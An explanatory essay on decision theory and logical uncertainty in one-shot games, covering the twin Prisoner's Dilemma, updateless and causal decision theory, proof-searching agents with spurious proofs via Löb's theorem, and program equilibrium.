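# Logical uncertainty and cooperation in one-shot games

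## One-shot games, decision theories and facts that are hard to prove

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions. Game theory covers cases where the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. In a one-shot game, the players play only once and can't reward or punish each other in later rounds, so any reason to cooperate must come from that single encounter. According to standard game theory, players have no such reason in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known one-shot game.

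Some decision theorists disagree about one-shot games in which the players' choices are logically linked, for example because both run the same program, or because one has read the other's program and can reason about what it will do. The outcome of such a game depends on facts that are fixed from the start, like the answer to a long sum, but that the players may be unable to work out in time. Part of the dispute is whether a commitment to cooperate makes sense only while the relevant fact remains unproved.

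### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoffs in units of utility, a measure of how much a player values an outcome. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Because it pays more whatever the other player does, game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, make the same comparison with a probability. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. The difference is 1 for every value of p, so no belief about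 the other player makes cooperation the better act. Yet if both players reason this way, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

The calculation uses the same p for both acts. This is uncontroversial when the players' choices are unrelated. When the choices are linked, the chance that the other player cooperates may depend on whether one supposes that one cooperates or defects, and decision theories disagree about how to make that supposition.

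### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. To find those effects, it imagines a world that matches the real one up to the moment of choice, changes only the choice, and traces what follows. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates this with the claim that if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, somebody else would have. Assessing that claim means keeping history fixed up to the shot, removing Oswald's decision, and asking whether a second gunman was waiting.

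The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the procedure a mathematical form. One draws a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, cuts every arrow that leads into the agent's act, sets the act to a chosen value, and recomputes everything the act affects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no arrow runs from one player's act to the other's, so p does not change and the causal agent defects. Soares and Fallenstein object that the procedure is incomplete because nobody has a general rule for deciding which part of the graph counts as the act. They note that a real agent consists of a great many transistors or neurons, and that the problem is worse for an agent spread over several machines.

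An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own act as evidence and chooses the act with the highest expected value, conditional on taking that act. This can lead a player to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it believes its choice is strongly enough correlated with the other player's.

Causal and evidential agents choose an act based on everything they have learnt so far. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy that looked best before it received its present information, then does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed. Wei Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), published on the internet forum LessWrong, though the name came later. Dai imagines an agent that knows its own source code and works out what would follow if that code returned one output rather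 than another for a given input.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the later, policy-choosing version as a formula. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where E ranges over the ways the world might go, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(f, E) is the weight that the agent gives to E on the supposition that it implements f. It does this before it receives any input. When the input X arrives, the agent looks up what the best mapping assigns to X and does that.

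LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with an ordinary coin. An experimenter tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result, and lets it ask for $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have asked for if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ.

Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this result and then compares its two acts has to guess what its simulated counterpart asked for on tails. If q is the probability that the counterpart asked for $20, then asking for $20 is worth 20q dollars on average and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent asks for $10 whenever q is below one third. On tails it would have made the same guess and also asked for $10, so the guess turns out to be right, and the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20. An agent that chooses a policy has four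 to compare. Asking for $20 on both results earns $20, asking for $10 on both earns $10, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so this agent asks for $20 on both.

LessWrong uses the example to distinguish two versions of Dai's theory. In the original version, the agent ignored the observation when assigning values but still evaluated one act at a time, so it could end up with the $10. Dai fixed this by having the agent choose its whole policy at once.

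The coin in that game doesn't affect what the sums are worth. Following the policy is more contentious when the observation reveals that doing so will now hurt the agent. In another LessWrong example, Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now only leave Alice worse off, so a causal agent would let the matter go. But Bob would not have stolen from somebody who reliably carries out her threats. If such people are rarely robbed, retaliation is a good policy that they seldom have to carry out, and an updateless Alice retaliates.

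According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an agent that updates first and an agent that chooses a policy behave identically in normal problems. They behave differently in some of the problems that philosophers call Newcomblike, where something in the environment predicts or resembles the agent's way of deciding.

Critics deny that a policy's good record can justify a losing act. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of a close relative of the updateless theory, discusses a version of Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes. A predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and has put $1,000,000 in the other only if it forecast that the player, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. The player sees both sums. The reviewer grants that almost everybody who leaves the $1,000 ends up with a million and that most of those who take both boxes end up with $1,000, but still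 considers taking both rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate this act, with the money in plain sight, or the pattern of behaviour it belongs to, and more facts about the boxes would not resolve that disagreement.

### Doubt about what logic settles

Dai's agent has to know what would follow from each output its code might return. Dai points out that it usually cannot be certain of this because it is not "logically omniscient". He assumes for the time being that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities, and leaves open how the subroutine might work.

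A logical fact is a statement that mathematics, or the text of a program, settles. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose algorithm is known but whose output is not. The output may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, in which case the observer has to look at the coin, because thinking will not help. Or the computer may be calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, in which case the observer could find the answer by doing the same calculation. The second case is an example of logical uncertainty, which is doubt about a logical fact due to limited computation rather than missing observations.

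Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The statement "the digit is a 7" is then a theorem, so it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the statement's negation, so the statement must have probability 0. An agent that obeys the laws of probability perfectly is thus certain of every theorem, however hard it is to prove. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

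The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with a bet. To comply with the theory, a person who has to stake money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem applied to logical consequence in general. He was among those who proposed suspending the law about implication until the agent has proved the implication. Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, sketched a rigorous way to assign such probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues object that suspending the law still leaves the agent without a probability to use in the meantime. Their own algorithm, logical induction, produces these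 probabilities by treating them as prices in a market.

People can assign sensible probabilities to claims they have not yet proved or disproved. Someone who knows no quick way to find the digits of pi should give a probability of about 10 per cent that some far digit is a 7, and about one half that it is even. A number theorist who meets an arbitrary hundred-digit whole number N, and has not yet tried dividing it by anything, can put the chance that it is prime at about 1/ln N, or roughly one in 230. The probabilities that a program's output will be 0 and that it will be 1 should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone has run the program. Enough work would turn each of these probabilities into 0 or 1, and none of them is a guess about the physical world.

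This last property makes logical facts unusual in games. The usual defence of the probability laws is that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But Garrabrant and colleagues observe that a bookmaker can cause such a loss just by knowing one logical fact that the agent does not. A player with more computing power therefore has something like inside information, even though the weaker player has the same data and lacks only the time to draw the conclusion. Writers on decision theory use this deliberately when they replace a coin toss with a logical coin, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even.

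### Proofs and their length

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a fixed symbolic language. Each statement is either an axiom, which needs no proof, or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. The last statement is the theorem. Papers in this literature often use Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. A simple program can check a formal proof by confirming that every statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

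A program can in principle search for a proof by listing every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever without ever revealing that there is none. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent searches for proofs of any length about the consequences of its actions. They concede that this requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop, and they offer the algorithm as a definition of good choice rather than as something to build.

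A limit on proof length makes the search for a proof finite. A statement is provable within k if it has a proof of at most k characters in the chosen system. There are only finitely many strings of at most k characters, so a program can check them all and correctly report whether any proves the statement. The search can still be slow, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of exactly 100 characters. An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that the statement is false. A statement can have a proof within a million characters but none within a thousand, so two players with different limits can examine the same statement and learn different things.

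The output of a program can be fixed and still be hard to find. If a program needs no input and makes no random choices, its text determines every step it will take, and therefore what it prints if it ever stops. But someone who has the text must still run the program or reason about it to learn the output, and the run may take longer than the game allows. If the program does stop, its output can always be proved by writing out the whole run step by step in the language of arithmetic, but that proof is about as long as the run.

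A proof of what a program prints can sometimes be far shorter than the program's run. Consider a program that counts to 10^100 and then prints "cooperate". No computer will ever finish the count, but a reader can see that the counting does not affect the last line and give a short proof that the program prints "cooperate". Suppose a second program prints "cooperate" if the 10^100th digit of pi is even and "defect" if it is odd. Its text is no longer than the first program's, but nobody knows a feasible way to find out what it prints.

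Programs are useful players in thought experiments because each can be given the other's source code before it moves. If each program ran the other to predict its move, each run would start another, and neither program would ever finish. Each can instead search for a proof about what the other's code does, which avoids the regress, and by Löb's theorem, both searches can succeed.

### Precommitment

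To precommit is to bind one's later choice. A person might do this by signing an enforceable contract, and a program by rewriting its own code. The thought experiment Parfit's Hitchhiker shows why an agent would want to precommit. A traveller is dying in the desert. An entirely selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift into town in return for a promise of $1,000 on arrival. No court would enforce the promise. The traveller values survival at $1,000,000 but does not care about keeping promises for their own sake. In Arbital's version, causal and evidential agents would both keep the money once in town. The driver can tell this from the traveller's face and drives on. While still in the desert, a causal agent would therefore bind itself to pay if it could.

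In LessWrong's terminology, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would bind itself to one choice beforehand but make a different one in the moment. Such an agent has a motive to modify itself. An updateless agent is meant to act as if it had already made every commitment it would have wished to make. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes keeping the theory's recommendations but dropping the claim that it is a theory of rational choice, and calling it something like "cooperating with your past self".

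The value of a commitment depends partly on whether it comes early enough to influence the other player. The hitchhiker gets a lift if he becomes trustworthy before the driver looks at him, but if he becomes trustworthy only on the outskirts of town, he pays $1,000 and gains nothing. It may also matter whether the agent commits before it has proved the relevant fact or, in the case of a coin, before it has seen the result. These two conditions are easy to confuse because in most stories the agent loses its influence and learns the fact at about the same time.

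A case that LessWrong analyses pulls them apart. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor, which many sources call Omega, tosses a coin. If the coin lands one way, it asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, it pays out a larger sum, but only to an agent whose simulated copy would have handed over the money when asked. Offer a causal agent the chance to commit before the predictor makes the copy, and it agrees to pay, since the copy will inherit the commitment. Offer it the same chance after the copying but before anyone reveals the coin, and it refuses. Its ignorance of the coin has not changed; only its influence has gone. An evidential agent still agrees at that later moment, because it regards its own decision as strong evidence about the copy's. It refuses only after it has learnt how the coin fell. (Both verdicts assume that the agent gives no thought to the possibility that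 it is itself the copy.)

Unlike a coin toss, a logical fact has no definite period before anyone knows it, because a digit of pi was odd or even long before the game began. Calling the fact unproved means that a particular player has searched for proofs up to a particular length and not found one. A player who can search proofs of up to a thousand characters may therefore commit without knowing something that the other player, with a limit of a million, already knew before the game.

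## Two identical agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are copies of one deterministic program. They receive the same information, cannot communicate, and know that they are copies. Each cares only about its own payoff. Since they always make the same move, either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the blog Technically Exists, describes the set-up as a way to make cooperation as easy and tempting as possible. Many decision theorists still recommend defecting.

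### The symmetry argument and the causal reply

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players in a symmetric game will reach the same decision, so each should compare only the outcomes in which their moves match. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter revived the argument in 1983 and called such players superrational. Between strangers, the argument relies on the disputed premise that there is only one rational way to play. It doesn't need that premise for exact copies, because their moves match whether or not they are rational. A copy can reason that it will get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and then cooperate out of self-interest.

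The argument works only if both players face the same choice. In the standard version of Newcomb's Problem, the predictor decides whether to put $1,000,000 in an opaque box and the player decides which boxes to take, so their choices aren't symmetric. According to *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, a superrational player would therefore take both boxes, even if the predictor were superrational too.

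The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. With the payoffs used here, a player gets 2 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if the player itself defects. The 2 corresponds to an opaque box that is full only if the copy cooperates, and the 1 corresponds to a visible box that the player takes by defecting. The copy's move takes the place of the predictor's forecast. Anyone who would take both boxes should therefore defect against a copy, and Lewis recommended both two-boxing and defecting.

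The causal argument for defection uses the same calculation as in the ordinary game, where defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the probability p that the other player cooperates. The causal theorist accepts that the two moves will match but denies that either causes the other, and so uses the same p to evaluate both acts. Soares and Fallenstein object that this relies on an impossible outcome, in which one copy defects while the other cooperates. They argue that if a player supposes that it cooperates, it should also suppose that its copy does.

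The causal theorist's best reply concedes that cooperative pairs do better, and so that it is better to be the kind of agent that cooperates with its copy. But a player in the middle of the game can't choose what kind of agent it has been. It can only choose an act, and defecting adds 1 to its payoff whatever the copy does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes this view in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version, two clones get five years in prison each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz agrees that the silent pairs fare better, but still thinks each clone should confess.

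Causal decision theorists and their critics can know every line of the players' code and still disagree about what to hold fixed when a player imagines acting differently. Causal theorists hold the copy's move fixed, while their critics hold fixed the fact that the same program produces both moves.

### When a causal agent would bind itself

Suppose a causal agent learns on Monday that somebody will copy it on Tuesday and that it will play against the copy on Wednesday. On Monday it can rewrite its program so that it cooperates with copies of itself. The copy will have the same instruction, so rewriting the program causes both players to cooperate, and the agent gets 2. If it leaves the program alone, both players will defect and it will get 1. The agent will therefore rewrite its program as long as doing so reduces its payoff by less than 1.

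If the agent gets its first chance to rewrite itself on Tuesday evening, after the copying, the change affects only one of the two programs. Binding itself is then worth 2p and staying free is worth 2p + 1, so it refuses. Its copy refuses for the same reason, and on Wednesday they get 1 each. Both would gladly press a button that bound the two of them at once, but neither has one. (The sums would change if the copy could read the commitment before moving, because the commitment might then affect what the copy did.)

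The agent knows the same things on both days. On Monday it may already have proved that its current program would defect on Wednesday, and that proof would give it a reason to rewrite the program. After the rewrite, a different program plays, but the theorem remains true because the old program would still defect if anyone ran it. So a commitment can make sense for a causal agent facing an exact copy even after the agent has proved the relevant logical fact, as long as the agent can still influence which program the copy runs.

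The instruction "cooperate if you are the copy, defect if you are the original" would earn the original 3, but exact copies with the same information can't follow it because neither knows which it is. If each had a label showing which it was, an agent that cared only about the original would write this instruction on Monday. But if the agent thought it was equally likely to be either one on Wednesday, the instruction would be worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

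The same reasoning determines what kind of successor a causal agent would write. The agent wants its successor to cooperate with any later copy of itself, because what the agent writes now will affect that copy's move. But if somebody copied the agent last week, nothing it writes today can affect that copy, so it wants its successor to defect against the copy and anything the copy writes. The copy reasons the same way and writes an identical successor. The two successors then defect against each other, although each would cooperate with a copy of itself made tomorrow. An updateless agent cooperates in both cases, so a causal agent that rewrites itself does not become updateless.

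Defenders of updateless theories count this against causal decision theory. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own way of deciding, and the causal agent fails that test on Monday. Schwarz separates the question of which agent an engineer should build from the question of how an agent should choose. He would also advise the engineer to keep causal decision theory but make the agent care about others. If a player adds w times the other player's payoff to its own, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 2 + 2w, compared with 3 for defecting. Cooperating against a defector is worth 3w, compared with 1 + w for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when w is greater than one half.

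Making an agent care about everybody works after the copying as well as before it, but such an agent also cooperates with strangers who defect, and gets 0 from them. A commitment limited to copies avoids that loss. One commenter on Schwarz's essay objects that adjusting an agent's values to get the right behaviour abandons the distinction between goals and strategies.

### A program that searches for proofs

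The updateless agent cooperates with its copy because it asks what would follow if their shared program returned one move or the other. This question is hard to make precise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent inside the world it reasons about takes only one action, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the rest. Slepnev (2010) proposed a precise version in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, which replaces the question with a search for proofs.

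In Slepnev's model, the world is a program that calls the agent and returns a utility. The agent is a program too, and can read the text of both. Slepnev used Newcomb's Problem as his example. For the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the world program U calls the agent A twice:

```
def U():
    mine = A()
    copy = A()
    return payoff(mine, copy)
```

Writing C for cooperate and D for defect, A searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u". Once it has found a value u for each act, it returns the act with the highest value. The search goes as follows:

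1. Both lines of U call the same program, which takes no input and makes no random choices. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that `mine` and `copy` are equal.
2. If A() = C, both are C and the payoff is 2. So "if A() = C, then U() = 2" is a theorem.
3. If A() = D, both are D and the payoff is 1. So "if A() = D, then U() = 1" is a theorem.
4. Since 2 is greater than 1, A returns C. The second call returns C as well, and U returns 2.

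The proofs in steps 2 and 3 use only the text of U, so the agent doesn't need to understand how it makes decisions or be told where its copies are. If the second line called a program with different text but provably the same output, the search could establish that too. Soares and Fallenstein count this as an advantage over drawing a graph of logical connections, which would require somebody to identify the copies first.

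The theorem about defection is true because A never returns D, and any statement "if P, then Q" is true when P is false. *Controlling Constant Programs*, another LessWrong post, observes that the consequences an agent derives for the acts it does not take look like consistent descriptions of possible worlds, even though they are not. They look consistent because the agent has not proved which act it will take. The agent can be certain of the payoffs and certain that its copy will match it, but it must still lack a proof of its own move.

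### How a valid proof can lead to defection

An agent that can prove it will not cooperate can also prove that cooperating pays nothing. From A() ≠ C, logic allows it to derive

$$A()=C \;\rightarrow\; U()=0$$

and, just as easily, that cooperating pays 3 or a million. If the agent finds the version with 0 first and stops looking, it will record 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, and defect. This is a spurious proof, a valid proof that an act has bad results which holds only because the agent does not take the act.

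Such proofs can cause the behaviour that makes them true. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how this happens with an agent that can take $5 or $10 and takes the $5. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) The twin game has the same structure, with payoffs of 1 and 2 in place of $5 and $10, because the two calls to A always return the same move.

Suppose that for each act, A tests the lower payoff in the table first. For cooperation it looks for a proof of 0 and then of 2, and for defection it looks for a proof of 1 and then of 3. It records the first value it can prove. Suppose also that A has a halting oracle, so that it can tell whether a proof exists, and that it knows its own search order. Then Peano arithmetic can carry out the following argument:

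1. Suppose there is a proof that A() = D.
2. Then there is also a proof that A() ≠ C, and so a proof of "if A() = C, then U() = 0".
3. A tests this statement first, so it records 0 for cooperation.
4. For defection it first tests "if A() = D, then U() = 1", which is a theorem, and records 1.
5. Since 1 is greater than 0, A returns D.

The argument proves that if "A() = D" is provable, then A() = D. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that whenever a system such as Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. So "A() = D" really is provable. The search finds everything described in steps 2 to 4, and A defects. Its copy does the same and they get 1 each, though neither has proved anything false. (The same theorem makes cooperation possible for FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.)

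*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) gives a second example, in which the agent receives its proof from outside. The world pays 5 for act 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent checks the proof and, if the proof validly shows that some act is best, does that act. The supplier searches for a proof of X, the statement that "act 1 yields 5, and any other act yields at most 5". If X has a proof, the supplier finds it, the agent does act 1, and X is true because the agent takes no other act. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is therefore provable, and the agent accepts 5 when it could have had 10.

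Slepnev's example involves a malicious supplier, but he warns that a designer could produce the same failure by accident. Suppose the world program performs a long calculation before it returns the 10. The genuine proof that the other act is better has to trace that calculation, so it becomes long, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. Trying the acts with short proofs first seems a harmless way to save time, but an agent that does this may end up with 5.

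### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to have the agent take any act it can prove it won't take. Before comparing payoffs, it checks whether the formal system proves A() ≠ a for any act a, and if so, it immediately does a. The rule came from Vladimir Nesov, and its users call it "playing chicken with the universe". In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) proved that an agent with this rule takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's Problem, and noted that the proof carries over to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

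In the twin game, if the system proved A() ≠ C, the agent would cooperate at once, making the theorem false. So if the system proves only truths, it can't prove A() ≠ C, and by the same argument it can't prove A() ≠ D. It also can't prove "if A() = C, then U() = 0", because it proves "if A() = C, then U() = 2", and the two together imply A() ≠ C. The agent therefore finds only the values 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and it cooperates.

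The rule has several drawbacks. To apply it, the agent must know that no proof of any length exists, which requires the halting oracle. The agent must also keep itself from knowing what it will do. An outsider who assumes that the system proves only truths can work out that A cooperates, but A cannot prove this within the system. Benson-Tilsen describes this as the agent sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and adds that it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could delete it. The rule also does not extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The nearest equivalent is to immediately take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

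The second repair changes the order of the search. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent starts with the best payoff and works down, taking the first act that it can prove leads to the payoff under consideration. In the twin game, it first looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3. The conclusion of any such proof would be false, because the agent would act on it by cooperating and get 2. It then looks for a proof that defecting yields 3, which would also be false, because the agent would defect and get 1. Next it tries a payoff of 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields it, and cooperates. The search ends there, before the agent reaches any spurious proof that an act leads to a lower payoff.

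This protection is only available to an agent evaluating its own acts. Soares and Fallenstein apply the search to a different program, which always picks Low over two better options, Medium and High. Peano arithmetic proves that this program doesn't pick Medium, so it also proves that if the program picks Medium, it gets the best payoff. If the search considers Medium before High, it identifies Medium as the program's best option, and nothing refutes that result because the program won't act on it.

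Changing the search order doesn't avoid the self-sabotage either. Benson-Tilsen proves that for simple agents that know their own search order, only one kind of order guarantees the best act whatever the payoffs are. The agent must first test every act for the highest payoff that any act could bring. Such an agent would do any act that it had proved it would not do, so it plays chicken without an explicit rule to do so.

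Slepnev's original agent needed no oracle because it searched only for proofs up to a fixed length. It then took the action with the largest payoff it had found. If a proof of A() ≠ C fitted within the limit with a little room to spare, so would a proof that cooperating pays 3. The agent would then cooperate, making A() ≠ C false, so a sound proof system has no such proof. With a generous limit, the agent therefore finds the genuine proofs and cooperates. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls the limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines how large it should be. If the genuine proof is longer than the limit, the agent won't find it.

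A commenter on that post suggested adding a small chance that the agent acts at random. Every act would then have a nonzero probability, so the agent could consider what usually follows from it without supposing anything impossible. But this fails in the twin game if the copies act at random independently. Suppose both normally cooperate. A copy that defects must have acted at random, while the other probably has not and is still cooperating, so defection appears to yield almost 3. Slepnev replied that the copies' random choices would have to be correlated, which he considered unrealistic in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

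Others have hoped to recognise spurious proofs by their length. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a proposal of this kind by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. In the counterexample, act 2 yields 5, while act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so would yield 10.

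Nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so act 1 should pay 10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent does act 1, it gets 0. If the agent does act 1, it has a proof that act 1 pays 10, and Peano arithmetic can also prove that the agent does act 1. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the payoff is 10, which implies its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can prove this only if it is inconsistent, in which case the payoff is 0. So the agent takes the 5. The derivation never establishes that the agent will avoid act 1, so checking for that step would not reveal a problem.

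### Copies that are only similar

Suppose the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability r and the opposite move otherwise. If the agent applies r to each move it considers, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r. Cooperating is better when r is above three quarters. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an opponent that matches 80 per cent of the time, which makes cooperating worth 1.6 and defecting worth 1.4. A causal agent still defects, because it treats the probability that the opponent cooperates as independent of its own move.

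The proof-searching agent can't do this calculation because the opponent's move depends partly on chance, so neither action has a provable payoff. It would need probabilities conditional on A() = C and on A() = D, one of which is false. Even without chance, the agent would need a way to tell how strongly its own output is related to the output of a similar program that never refers to it. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for this. They doubt that an agent could always recognise its own algorithm when it is written in another programming language or deliberately obscured.

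Slepnev gave a similar assessment in the discussion of his 2011 post. He considered the game solved for identical programs with identical payoffs when an oracle is available. He rated different programs as moderately difficult and different payoffs as very difficult, with "no foothold at all". A difference in computing time can also undermine the symmetry. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Wei Dai describes two updateless agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, one with 10^100 steps to decide and the other with vastly more. The second agent has time to simulate the first and derive its move. It can then treat that move as settled, and defecting gives it a payoff 1 higher than cooperating.

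A commenter on Schwarz's essay described a more practical case in which three identical autopilots control an aircraft by majority vote. Each autopilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and in that case the safest course is to land at the nearest airport. If each autopilot considers only what its own vote causes, all three may vote to divert every flight. Schwarz thought this showed that the system was badly designed. But he then imagined three human pilots, not necessarily clones, voting on the same data, and was puzzled that causal decision theory seems to recommend diverting.

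### Supposing that a program returns something else

Schwarz also objects to updateless agents and their relatives asking what would happen if their program returned a given output. If a program with no input returns C, then "the program returns D" is mathematically false. Asking what would happen if it returned D therefore requires reasoning from an impossible supposition, and he argues that nobody has a good account of how to do that.

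He gives three reasons for doubt. First, mathematicians reason from false suppositions when they prove something by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, including absurdities. By that standard, if the program returned D, the player would get 1 and would also get a million. Second, an agent that supposes the false output while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Third, it is unclear what else should change under the supposition. If the program also plays other games, a player who supposes a different output in this one needs to know whether to keep its outputs in the others fixed. Otherwise the player might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

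The proof-searching agent partly resolves the first doubt. *Controlling Constant Programs* explains that if the agent could prove two different payoffs for the same act, it could prove that it would not take that act, and a well-designed search rules this out. The agent therefore finds one payoff for each act, and in the twin game these are the intuitive ones. But the consistency example shows that the only payoff an agent finds for an act can still be wrong. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* makes the related point that the statement about the act not taken has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found a proof of it.

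Some impossible suppositions do seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein, writing before Schwarz, give the example that internet encryption would fail if P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A description of that failure would still seem right if somebody proved the claim false. They admit that formal logic gives no way to distinguish such a description from nonsense, and that a satisfactory general method may not exist. They see some hope in a theory of logical uncertainty, since an agent can know its own source code without knowing what the code will return. This bears on Schwarz's second doubt, because an agent that hasn't worked out its output can give each possible move a probability above 0 and ask what would follow from it, although the difficulty returns once the agent has proved which move it will make.

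Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent that cooperates here". In the twin game this favors cooperation, because the copy is the same kind of agent, so the comparison is between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The suggestion is less helpful to a program that has access to its own source code, because the code already determines what kind of agent it is. The program must still consider a move that its code rules out, and it can do so without contradiction only until it proves which move that is.

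## Two programs that cooperate if they can prove the other will

In the twin game, the causal agent refused to bind itself after it had been copied, because its commitment could no longer influence its copy. If the players instead write programs that read each other's code before moving, each player can influence the opponent's move through the code they write.

### Submitting a program

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player writes and submits a program without knowing what the other player will submit. A computer gives each program the text of the other, runs both, and pays the players according to the moves the programs return. The players can't change their programs after submitting them, and they play only once.

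Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), trace the idea to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who suggested in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that players might begin by exchanging numbers that encode their programs. The economist Preston McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), independently described a program that cooperates with its exact copy and defects against everything else. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

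The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz supplied the general concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Write U₁(P, Q) and U₂(P, Q) for the payoffs of the two players when the first submits P and the second submits Q. The pair is a program equilibrium if, for all other programs P′ and Q′,

$$U_1(P,Q)\ge U_1(P',Q)\quad\text{and}\quad U_2(P,Q)\ge U_2(P,Q').$$

In words, neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's program stayed the same. Two CliqueBots meet this condition. They cooperate and earn 2 each, but if one player submitted any other program, the remaining CliqueBot would defect and that player would get at most 1.

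A causal agent can submit CliqueBot for ordinary causal reasons. The opponent's program reads the agent's submitted text before it moves, so the choice of text affects the opponent's move. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Suppose the agent thinks the other player will submit CliqueBot with probability q and otherwise DefectBot, a program that always defects. Submitting CliqueBot is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, while submitting DefectBot is worth 1. The agent uses the same q in both calculations, as causal decision theory requires, and CliqueBot is still worth more whenever q is above zero.

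Submitting a program works as a precommitment because the player submits it before the opponent's program reads it and can't revise it afterward. A causal agent that had to play in person, against a program that had already read its code, would be in much the same position as the player in Newcomb's Problem. It would treat the reading as something it can't change, and defect. A program that could predict this would defect too, and each would get 1.

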